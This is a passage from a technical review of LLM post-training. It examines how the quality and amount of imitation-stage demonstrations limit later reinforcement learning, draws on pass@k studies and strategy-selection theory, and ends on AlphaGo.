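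K is the permitted KL distance, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second quantity in the brackets arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and even a perfect judge can't identify an answer better than the best of those.

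A fixed distance limit eventually makes further comparisons useless. If K is 5 and one answer in a thousand suits a given prompt, the maximum gain in the formula stops rising after about 74,000 comparisons, at about 3.2 standard deviations above the imitation model. If the designer raises K as comparisons accumulate, the maximum gain also rises, but slowly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons takes about 130 billion.

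Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, comparing answers from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chatbot. They trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of these judgments, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gains, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve based on log M fitted almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth was also slow with larger reward models and when about a third of the labels differed from the judge's true ranking. However, the team used no human judges and did not train a policy.

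The formula treats the starting policy's answers as average, but a simple extension can estimate how much a poor imitation stage might lower the final reward. Suppose a poor stage lowers every answer's reward by half a standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. If the gain is σ√(2 log M), the poor start needs about 4,100 comparisons to match what a good start achieves with 600, and about 4.2 million to match a good start with 300,000. With equal numbers of comparisons, the poor start stays half a standard deviation behind.

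That gap is permanent only because every comparison in the example uses answers from the original policy and quality has no upper limit. If people instead judge new answers after each round, the policy can build on its earlier improvements, and its starting point should matter less, as it did in Kim and colleagues' analysis.

Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with different KL penalties had about the same true score when they had moved equally far from the starting policy, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. It suggests that a strong penalty is useful while the reward model is unreliable, but limits what the policy can learn from feedback once the reward model is reliable.

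The imitation model also becomes a worse guide to quality as the policy improves. When Stiennon and colleagues had people compare summaries from their preference-trained models, the imitation model's probabilities predicted people's choices no better than chance, while their reward models predicted them correctly 62% of the time. By then, a penalty for answers that are improbable under the imitation model no longer favours the better ones, although it still keeps the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on.

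Moving too far is the easier of the two errors to detect. Meta included answers from both the new and the previous version of its chatbot in each new batch of comparisons, so it would have quickly noticed if people liked the new version less. Such comparisons don't reveal when a policy has stayed too close, because nobody sees the better answers it could have given. A developer can check for this by training a second policy with a weaker penalty and asking people to compare the two.

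## Experiments that vary the imitation stage before reinforcement learning

Several teams have changed a language model's example answers, or the amount of imitation, while keeping the later training the same. A lasting limit is defined by comparing two copies of a learner, and these experiments come close to that comparison. Most of them use reinforcement learning with checkable answers, which gives a cleaner signal than people do, so a model that recovers from a bad start this way might not recover under human feedback. A model that fails to recover might still do so under human feedback, because people can rank wrong answers, while a checker usually gives them all the same score.

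Most of the studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to each question, a program checks them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. If a group's answers are all wrong or all right, the model learns nothing from that question. With eight answers per question, about 92% of groups contain no right answer if each answer has a 1% chance of being right, compared with about 17% if the chance is 20%.

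### Corrupted worked solutions

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) systematically tested bad examples in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions.

To make the errors realistic, they collected 601 wrong answers from a trained model and identified six common mistakes: miscalculating, inventing a number, using the wrong operation, putting a number in the wrong place, adding a step and forgetting a step. A program then inserted one mistake into a correct solution and carried it through the remaining steps. For example, when "6 × 2 = 12" became "8 × 2 = 16", the next line changed from 12 × 3/2 = 18 to 16 × 3/2 = 24.

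Misra and colleagues varied the type of mistake, its position (the first or last equation) and the share of examples affected, from 10% to 100%. They also varied whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. Including one fully correct set, this produced 361 sets of examples. For each set, the model first imitated the examples and then trained with GRPO on the original, correct problems.

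The model's score was the chance that at least one of two attempts was right. After imitation alone, the score fell from 43.6% with correct examples to an average of 13.8% when every example was corrupted, and it was almost zero in the worst single case. After reinforcement learning, it was about 60% at every level of corruption. The averages stayed within half a percentage point of the result for correct examples, and the worst single case was 1.8 points below it. With 1,319 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

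Training continued until accuracy stopped improving, so the result is good evidence that the corrupted examples imposed no lasting limit. It doesn't show whether those examples slowed learning, because the comparison was between final scores. The KL penalty, at a strength of 0.01, was also too weak to keep the model close to its poor starting point.

Misra and colleagues then replaced the worked solutions with three-line sums, which showed the model how to lay out an answer but almost nothing about how to solve the problems. Some of the sums were wrong, including one that gave 655 + 115 as 26.

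| Examples imitated first | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| Full solutions, all correct | 60.7% |
| Full solutions, all corrupted | about 60% |
| Eight three-line sums, correct | 60.9% |
| Eight three-line sums, wrong | 69.3% |

The results outside the table don't support the idea that wrong sums are better than correct ones. Among sets of 8 to 256 sums, the best wrong set reached 69.3% and the best correct set reached 69.8%. The eight correct sums were the only set of sums that did not clearly beat full solutions. The gap in the table between the two sets of eight may be due more to chance in training than to the wrong arithmetic.

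Misra and colleagues explain their results by proposing that the examples teach the model how to lay out its working and mark its final answer, while reinforcement learning teaches it how to reach the right answer. Layout mattered because the checker accepted only answers in an exact format. The model trained without examples often laid out its answers badly, but given 32 attempts it produced at least one accepted answer to 80% of the problems, so its low score reflects unreliability more than an inability to solve them.

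They also suggest that full solutions narrow the model's search by training it heavily on particular ways of solving these problems. This is plausible, but the full solutions differed from the sums in both content and number. At the stated settings, the eight sums give the model 8 updates, while the full set of solutions gives it about 7,000. An experiment with eight full solutions, or with thousands of short sums, would show which difference mattered.

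The study used only one small model and one dataset, and the conditions favoured recovery. Before this training, the model solved 22% of the problems on its first attempt, so right answers were common enough to reinforce. Most corrupted solutions also contained only one original mistake, and the rest of the working followed from it. Misra and colleagues expect larger models to need even less help from examples, but they haven't tested this.

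### Wrong solutions and mismatched ones

Cai, Wang and colleagues (*How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, 2025) found a similar tolerance for wrong examples in puzzles. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, on eight kinds of puzzle and collected its solutions to new puzzles. They trained one fresh copy of the model on the right solutions and another on the wrong ones, then trained both with the same reinforcement learning and no KL penalty.

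Imitating wrong solutions generally led to the same gains or losses as imitating right ones, except on one kind of puzzle. The researchers couldn't make this comparison for Sudoku because the model never solved one, so there were no right solutions to imitate. In Countdown, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target, a larger model scored 37.5% after imitating one kind of solution and 40.5% after imitating the other.

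Shuffled examples, in which Cai and colleagues paired well-formed solutions with the wrong questions, did far more damage. In Countdown and Arc 1D, where the model must find the rule that changes one row of coloured cells into another, reinforcement learning recovered almost no reward after 60 to 80 updates and then stalled. One output from a model trained this way contained a series of sums, a statement that the result matched the target, and then an unrelated expression as the answer.

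Training on wrong solutions still teaches a model to use the numbers in a question, as long as each solution is paired with its own question. If the solutions are shuffled among questions, the model learns to ignore those numbers and can then be right only by luck. The two tests also differed in where the solutions came from, since a trained model wrote the wrong ones and a program wrote the shuffled ones. But the program's solutions worked well before they were shuffled, so the mismatch between questions and solutions probably caused the failure.

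These program-written examples also show that content can matter after all. Cai and colleagues varied how many times each solution took a wrong step and then backtracked. The table gives the accuracy of the three-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning.

| Wrong turns in each example | Arc 1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 23.4% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
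| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 (5 for Sudoku) | 86.1% | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 3 (10 for Sudoku) | 84.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |

In Countdown, flawless solutions led to a worse result than no examples. They show the right first step but not how to find it, so a model that imitates them may learn to commit to a guess. One wrong turn per example was best for all three models in the main experiment and for a newer one. The Sudoku results are less regular, and the two zeros suggest unstable training. Even so, the idea that examples teach only layout doesn't fit these puzzles. All the solutions were correct and neatly laid out, yet a gap of more than 30 points remained in Countdown after the same later training.

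### Imitated reasoning in vision-language models

Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, found clear harm from the imitation stage in models that answer questions about images. The demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that reads only text, so another model first described each image in words. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the description, and the researchers kept the solutions whose final answers were correct.

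They trained two versions of Qwen2-VL-7B on 25,000 of these solutions before GRPO. The version that already followed instructions averaged 19.8 on six visual maths tests with imitation first and 32.5 without it. It had scored 28.8 before either stage, so the two stages together made it worse. The base version averaged 25.7 with imitation and 30.7 without. In a smaller model, training on as few as 5,000 examples before GRPO lowered performance by an average of 13.5%.

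Imitation raised that smaller model's reward at the start of GRPO but lowered its final reward. After 10,000 imitation examples, the model started with a reward of about 0.20, compared with 0.05 for a model without imitation. It finished at about 0.35, while the model without imitation reached about 0.50. Chen and colleagues conclude that imitation raises the lower bound on performance but may reduce the upper bound. They attribute this to "pseudo reasoning", in which the model copies its demonstrator's hesitations and self-corrections without the underlying skill.

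The evidence for a reduced upper bound is weaker than the evidence for harm. Reinforcement learning lasted only 49 steps, a single pass through the questions, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap. The researchers also chose the examples to which similar models assigned the lowest probability, because they expected the model to learn more from harder examples. This probably increased the mismatch between the examples and the model's own reasoning. The study is still relevant to preference feedback because a learned reward model scored the answers to open-ended questions.

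### High scores after imitation

Developers often choose the imitation-trained model with the highest test score, expecting it to remain the best after reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues tested this expectation in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments with Llama-3-8B, the score after imitation explained only 43% of the variation in the final score on seven maths tests.

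Two changes to the imitation stage raised the score after imitation without raising the score after reinforcement learning. The first was repeating the training examples. Mistral-NeMo-12B's score after imitation kept rising through four passes over the same examples, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped rising after two passes. Compared with two passes, eight gave a better score after imitation and a visibly worse one after reinforcement learning. The second change was training on the shortest solutions, which the model learned quickly because they resembled its own writing. Models trained on solutions of varied length gained more during reinforcement learning.

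In most experiments, however, two passes over half the examples worked better than one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning. Results also depended on the base model. Imitation substantially raised Qwen3-4B's initial score, but more repetition lowered its final score.

High imitation scores were misleading, but imitation scores still helped predict final scores, with a rank correlation between 0.69 and 0.78. Misra and colleagues found almost no correlation in their data, but nearly all their final scores lay within two points of one another, which left very little variation to predict. Their experiments also mainly varied the correctness of the examples, whereas Kang and colleagues varied their number, repetition and length.

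A better predictor was the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was right. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question 40% of the time. The first scores higher with one attempt, 50% against 40%. With 64 attempts, it still scores 50%, while the second scores almost 100%. GRPO can improve the second model on every question, but it has nothing to reinforce in the first, because that model's answers to any one question are all right or all wrong.

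This predictor had a rank correlation with final scores of 0.92 to 0.98. The model's error on held-out examples was also a good predictor, and it rose sharply when the model had trained on the same data too many times. Neither is likely to be reliable everywhere, since Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared different imitation methods and found that scores from many attempts didn't always rank them correctly. Its results for single attempts agree with those of Kang and colleagues. For Qwen3-1.7B, the method with the best score after imitation had the worst score after reinforcement learning.

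### Loss of randomness after long imitation

Imitation training raises the probability of each word in an example, and the training loss reaches zero only when that probability is 100%. Repeated passes over the examples therefore keep making alternative words less likely, even after the model has learned the task. Researchers measure the remaining variety by the average entropy of the model's next-word predictions.

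Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on maths solutions for either 2 or 32 passes. The 2-pass model solved 15.2% of test problems on the first attempt and the 32-pass model solved 15.8%, but their entropies were 0.184 and 0.024. Assuming entropy is in the usual natural-logarithm units, if every word were a choice between two options, the 2-pass model would pick the less likely option about once in 22 words and the 32-pass model about once in 280.

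The model with 32 passes gained much less from reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that its training signals were larger but changed its parameters less. They repaired the model by averaging its parameters with those of the original model, then restoring the original values of the neurons most responsible for its overconfidence. Reinforcement learning then improved it again. The harm therefore lasted only if developers continued training the overtrained model without repairing it.

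Long imitation can also weaken skills outside the examples. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained models on a card game whose goal is to make 24 from four cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test. On that test, the success rate of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model peaked at 17.5% early in imitation and fell to 9.0% by the end. Reinforcement learning raised it to 15.4%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. A later version of the work, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025), reports that such recovery works only from a limited range of imitation checkpoints and usually doesn't exceed the early peak.

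The simplest remedy is to stop imitation training earlier. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on signal-processing maths and found that reinforcement learning worked noticeably better from an intermediate checkpoint than from the final one. But developers may not know when to stop until they have run the expensive reinforcement learning stage from several checkpoints.

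*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead limits how fast imitation changes the model. The method compares the probability of each example word with its probability under a recent copy of the model. Once the new probability is more than 1.28 times the old one, that word stops contributing to training until the program updates the copy. A word that starts at 1% therefore needs about 19 updates of the copy to reach 90%. The method doesn't limit the final probability, but in tests lasting around ten passes through the examples, it avoided the collapse in entropy that ordinary imitation produced.

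In maths, the method made only a small difference. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower after proximal imitation than after ordinary imitation (47.0 versus 48.0), but higher once reinforcement learning was added (53.3 versus 52.4). A Llama model showed the same reversal.

The effect was much larger in a test with preference comparisons, which bears more directly on learning from people. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, then trained it on the comparisons with DPO. The table gives the model's win rates on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 (corrected for length) and Arena-Hard.

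| Imitation method | AlpacaEval 2, before DPO | AlpacaEval 2, after DPO | Arena-Hard, before DPO | Arena-Hard, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2% | 17.0% | 17.9% | 26.5% |
| Proximal, double length | 12.0% | 19.3% | 17.4% | 30.2% |
| Proximal | 11.8% | 23.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |

The ranking of the imitation methods reversed after DPO. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary imitation had already made the preferred answers common and the rejected ones rare, which left DPO with little contrast to learn from. Every row used the same examples, so the worse result after DPO came from how the model imitated them, not from their quality. The experiment used one model and one fixed set of comparisons, and it can't show whether more feedback would have closed the gap.

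Some reported gains from alternative ways of combining imitation and reinforcement learning were due to bugs in the training software, according to a re-examination described in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026). With the bugs corrected, plain imitation followed by reinforcement learning did best.

### Why some models recover

Whether a model recovers depends more on coverage, or how often it still gives good answers after imitation, than on whether its examples were correct. Wrong examples did little harm in grade-school maths and most of the puzzles, while correct ones held models back in Countdown and the visual tests.

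The amount of imitation affects what later training can teach, but no fixed amount is safe. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained Mistral-Small-24B on general chat examples before reinforcement learning in maths. Ten steps of imitation did little harm, but more than 20 substantially reduced the final score. Twenty steps cover about 10,000 examples, or 2.5% of one pass through the data, so repetition can't have caused the harm. More likely, the examples replaced useful behaviours that this large model already had. The reinforcement learning lasted at most 100 iterations, so longer training might have undone some of the harm.

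Imitation is more likely to help a model that is weak at the particular task, whatever its size. Yu and colleagues cite work on vision-language models in which imitation helped later training when the base model was weak and could hurt when it was strong. In *Player-1* (2026), a nine-billion-parameter model learned to play video games. Imitation raised its success rate in Minecraft only from 12.7% to 17.7%, but after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the model with imitation succeeded 51.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the one without it. In this case, the score after imitation greatly understated the value of the examples.

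Results also depend on how well the examples match their questions and how varied the model's answers are. A weak model that gives varied, relevant answers can be a better starting point for reinforcement learning than a more accurate one that repeats itself. Poor examples are most harmful when they are numerous, consistent and unlike what a capable model would write, because imitating them can then remove good behaviour the model already had.

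Recovery also depends on what the later feedback measures. In Zhu and colleagues' maths experiments, ordinary imitation cut the Qwen model's score on a test of following instructions from 73.9 to 54.4. Reinforcement learning on maths answers then raised its maths scores but left the instruction-following score at 53.9. More maths questions would probably not have helped, because the reward didn't depend on following instructions. With proximal imitation instead, the model scored 73.7 after the same reinforcement learning. Human comparisons could in principle restore such a skill if people judged answers to prompts that required it.

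*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) deliberately reduced the share of high-risk cases in a medical model's diagnostic examples. The resulting model did well on average but was weak on those cases. The paper warns that reinforcement learning could repair this weakness in principle but might not in practice. If 1% of the cases used in reinforcement learning are high-risk, and the model handles each of those correctly 1% of the time, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight answers would contain a correct response to a high-risk case. Including more high-risk cases at this stage would make correct responses appear sooner, without changing the original examples.

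## Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the starting model

A model that recovers from bad examples may only be regaining abilities it had before it saw them. If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, longer training won't add the ones the starting model lacks. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether it can add abilities, mostly using tasks with checkable answers, and much of the disagreement is about how to measure what a model can already do.

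### Counting what a model can solve

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of solving it within k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and pass@k averages this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A larger k also counts problems that the model solves only occasionally. If p is 1%, a single try nearly always fails, but 1,000 tries all fail only about once in 23,000 cases. Pass@k at a large k is therefore an estimate of which problems are already within the model's range.

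The table shows two imaginary training runs on a test of ten problems.

| | Before training | After run A | After run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving each of five easy problems | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of solving each of two hard problems | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of solving each of two other hard problems | 1% | 20% | 0.01% |
| Chance of solving the last problem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass@1 | 25% | 53% | 49% |
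| Pass@1,000 | 90% | 90% | 72% |

Run A doubles the model's accuracy, but the model can solve the same nine problems as before. Run B also raises accuracy, but it makes correct answers to two of the hard problems so rare that the model will usually miss them in 1,000 tries. After run B, the model does better than the original with one try and worse with 1,000, so the two models' pass@k curves cross.

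### Crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found crossing curves like these in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions of each trained by reinforcement learning on maths. They ran similar comparisons for programming and for maths questions with images. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the starting models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a maths test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

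In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a hard competition for school students, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. For two of those problems, Yue and colleagues checked how probable the trained model's solutions were under the starting model, and found that they were the kinds of answer it tended to give. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the starting model could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 when allowed up to 64 tries at each.

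Yue and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the loss at large k. Making the trained model's word choices more random recovered only part of it, as did sampling 32 answers per question during training instead of 8. A weak KL penalty, which discourages departures from the starting model, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Huang and colleagues had already proved that a penalty towards a fixed reference can fail to protect the starting model's rarer answers. By contrast, a Qwen model fine-tuned on solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, solved more problems than the original at every k.

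### Lucky guesses and rare answers

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, leaving out one ambiguous case. The curves also crossed in programming, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests. Lucky guesses don't explain the main result, although the AIME check covers very few problems.

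It is harder to say whether an answer that takes thousands of tries counts as available. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomically large k, even random words would eventually contain the right solution, but they reply that they used feasible values, such as 128 and 1,024. Still, someone with 1,000 answers and no way to check them can't tell which is right. For that person, a model whose success rate rises from 0.1% to 50% has gained a new ability, whatever its pass@1,000 was before.

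When solutions are long, it is even harder to tell a new ability from greater reliability. A model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million tries, so its pass@1,000 is about 0.1%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the problem on the first try 36% of the time. The rise in pass@1,000 would look like a new ability, but the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

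In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the changes reinforcement learning makes to a model can be small and local. Training raised the pass@1 of a four-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. They also had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's preferred next word wherever the two models disagreed. This changed about 4% of the words and raised pass@1 to 18.4%. Sampling that favoured the untrained model's most probable solutions brought no consistent gain on AIME, so training had done more than strengthen that model's existing preferences. With 256 tries, the hybrid of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model only 61.4%, which suggests that the gain in accuracy did not require much of the trained model's loss in coverage.

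### Longer training

The ProRL project (2025) objected that most experiments stop too soon. It argued that a few hundred training steps don't give a model time to find new ways of reasoning, according to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025). *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes ProRL's results as mixed. With prolonged training, the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar ones, and levelled off on others.

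In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including a second version of ProRL's, with the models they started from. On physics problems, when answers were limited to the roughly 8,000 tokens used in training, the ProRL model's entire gain came from finishing its answers within the limit. Across all 20 models, problems that the starting model failed in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points to pass@1 on any of four maths and physics sets. The trained model solved 144 physics problems that the starting model did not, but only 3.5% of those successes, or about five, were confirmed when Yang resampled or read the answers.

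This is good evidence that many reported gains are not new abilities, but it doesn't refute ProRL. Yang tested no programming or puzzles, where ProRL reported its clearest growth. All 20 models also started from models that had already learned long reasoning, often by imitating a stronger model, which may have left less to discover.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both outcomes in a single model. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 maths problems. On AIME 2024, its pass@1 rose and its pass@1,024 fell, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On BoxNet, a planning task that the model could rarely do, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on a programming test.

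The difference may depend on how much a model can already do. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to recognise images, showing it some classes far more often than others, and then applied reinforcement learning. Practice on the rare classes widened coverage at first, but with longer training the network began to forget the common ones. On this account, a model that is weak at a task learns to solve new problems and has few old ones to forget, while a strong model can forget enough old problems to hide its gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that models most easily lose the ability to solve problems they can solve but rarely do.

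### Combining known skills

A model could also go beyond its starting point by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with functions that alter a string of letters. If f reverses a word and g repeats its last letter, then applying f and then g turns "cat" into "tacc". Once a model knew the individual functions, reinforcement learning taught it to work out combinations it had never seen, including chains longer than those in training. Training the model to predict the next word on the same data did not teach it to do this. In maths, *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems made by joining two others. A four-billion-parameter model then scored 69.4% on three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after training on ordinary problems.

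Other studies found limits to this. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained with reinforcement learning produced unfamiliar kinds of arithmetic expression in Countdown but stayed unreliable on certain lopsided ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that mastered two maths skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) had more success with programming, and suggests this is because a programmer can often join two pieces of code as they stand, whereas joining two pieces of maths may take a new idea. In the last two studies, models solved almost none of the problems that required a qualitatively different kind of solution.

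The evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new combinations of existing skills is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can teach new skills, at least for the fairly small models in these experiments. Learning new combinations still depends on what earlier training covered. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained only by reinforcement learning stayed below 3% on chains of four string functions. A model that first imitated worked examples of combined functions scored about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised its score to about 50%.

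### Problems with no correct answer to learn from

The failure below 3% has a simple mathematical cause. GRPO, the training method in most of these studies, gives each answer in a group the weight

(reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

With one right answer out of eight, the right answer gets a weight of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every weight is zero, which is why GRPO learns nothing from such a group. (Programs add a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.)

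Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a curriculum to get round this. Their method has three steps:

1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times, which sorts the problems from easy to unsolved.
2. A stronger model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems that lie close to the limit of what the model can solve, and the model imitates them.
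3. The model trains with GRPO on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every group fails.

They repeated this three times with each of five models. On three maths tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the starting models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 tries, and the models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of these. The trained models still left 350 problems unsolved in total, so they must also have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

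The result shows that a training programme can move the limit, but not that reinforcement learning moved it. The new ideas may have come from the teacher's solutions, and Cai, Fang and colleagues report no results for a model trained to imitate those solutions without reinforcement learning. Some scores are also puzzling. One of the starting models, a recent DeepSeek reasoning model, solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on its first try and only 16.7% in 256 tries. Such low scores suggest that many answers were cut off or misread, in which case part of the gain may come from finishing answers before the cutoff, as in Yang's study. The paper also gives two different pass@1 scores, 63.9% and 46.1%, for the same trained model on the same test.

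### Which strategies survive training

Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of how imitation and reinforcement learning differ. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebra, and then carries it out. They proved that on a training problem, ideal reinforcement learning with a very small KL penalty removes the strategies that don't work and keeps all those that do, in their original proportions:

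new probability of a working strategy = old probability / total old probability of all working strategies

Ideal imitation keeps only the strategy in the demonstration. Suppose a model uses strategy A half the time, B 40% of the time and C 10% of the time, and only B and C work. Reinforcement learning raises B to 80% and C to 20%. Imitating a demonstration of C raises C to 100% and eliminates B, even though B also works. On new problems, the model keeps the strategies with the most support from similar training problems, so both methods can discard a strategy the new problem needs.

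Together, the two results imply that if imitation has reduced B to zero, later reinforcement learning can't bring it back. In practice, imitation training stops before any probability reaches zero, so experiments are needed to show how close real training comes to this limit.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small Qwen model a kind of arithmetic with relabelled numbers. In some problems, the model was given a number and a list of operations and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the original number. They trained one copy of the model to imitate solutions that worked forwards through the operations, another to imitate solutions that worked backwards, and a third to imitate an equal mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forward-only model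 levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the model trained on both reached at least 95%.

Every demonstration was correct, so a lack of variety held two of the models back. Their scores had stopped rising, which is better evidence of a lasting limit than a gap at the end of a short run. However, the models had gone through the examples 20 times, and a KL penalty then discouraged them from moving away from what they had learned. With fewer passes, they might have kept some of the other strategy.

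*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) collected 256 solutions per problem from models at different stages of training and grouped those with similar wording. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, but also the number of distinct right ones. Imitation increased the number of distinct right solutions and left many wrong ones in place. This need not contradict the theorem, because the models had imitated DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoner, on a large and varied set of problems, and their training had not continued until only the demonstrated strategies remained. Imitation can add new strategies while still crowding out others, and a narrow or clumsy set of demonstrations would add fewer.

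Cheng and colleagues found the same narrowing from reinforcement learning when they grouped solutions by strategy. The average number of strategies in up to 16 answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

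### What carries over to preference feedback

Most of this evidence concerns limits set by pretraining, when a model learns from a large collection of text. The main starting models in the maths tests by Yue and colleagues had not been trained to imitate example answers, so the crossing curves from those tests can't show that poor demonstrations restrict later learning. The experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues is more relevant because it varied the demonstrations and kept the later training the same.

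Human comparisons can also provide a signal when every answer in a group fails. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each right 30% of the time. Only about one in 21,000 groups of eight answers would contain a fully correct solution, so checking only the final answer provides almost no signal. But in 46% of pairs, one answer gets further than the other before its first mistake. People can rank these pairs if they can spot the mistakes; otherwise, they may prefer whichever answer sounds more confident. Training on accurate rankings can improve the early steps until complete solutions become common enough to find.

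However, ranking failures doesn't teach the model a strategy missing from its answers. Someone comparing two answers from the backward-only model would nearly always see two backward solutions, and could at best reward the one with fewer errors. Writing a few forward solutions for the model to imitate may teach it to work forwards more quickly than waiting for one to appear among its answers.

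## Large systems built with and without human demonstrations

AI companies have built some large systems in pairs, one that started from human demonstrations and one that did not. These pairs are weaker evidence than controlled experiments, because the developers also changed other things and didn't vary the quality of the demonstrations while keeping everything else fixed. In addition, almost all the feedback came from game results and answer checkers rather than human preferences. Comparing a pair can show whether a system outperformed the people it imitated, but not how much better it would have been with better demonstrations.

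### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, started from human games, and this clearly didn't limit either to human-level play. In the earlier version, one network learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. A second learned to predict the winner from games the program played against itself. To choose a move, the program searched through possible continuations, using the first network to pick promising moves and the second to help judge the resulting positions. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. The later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 online.

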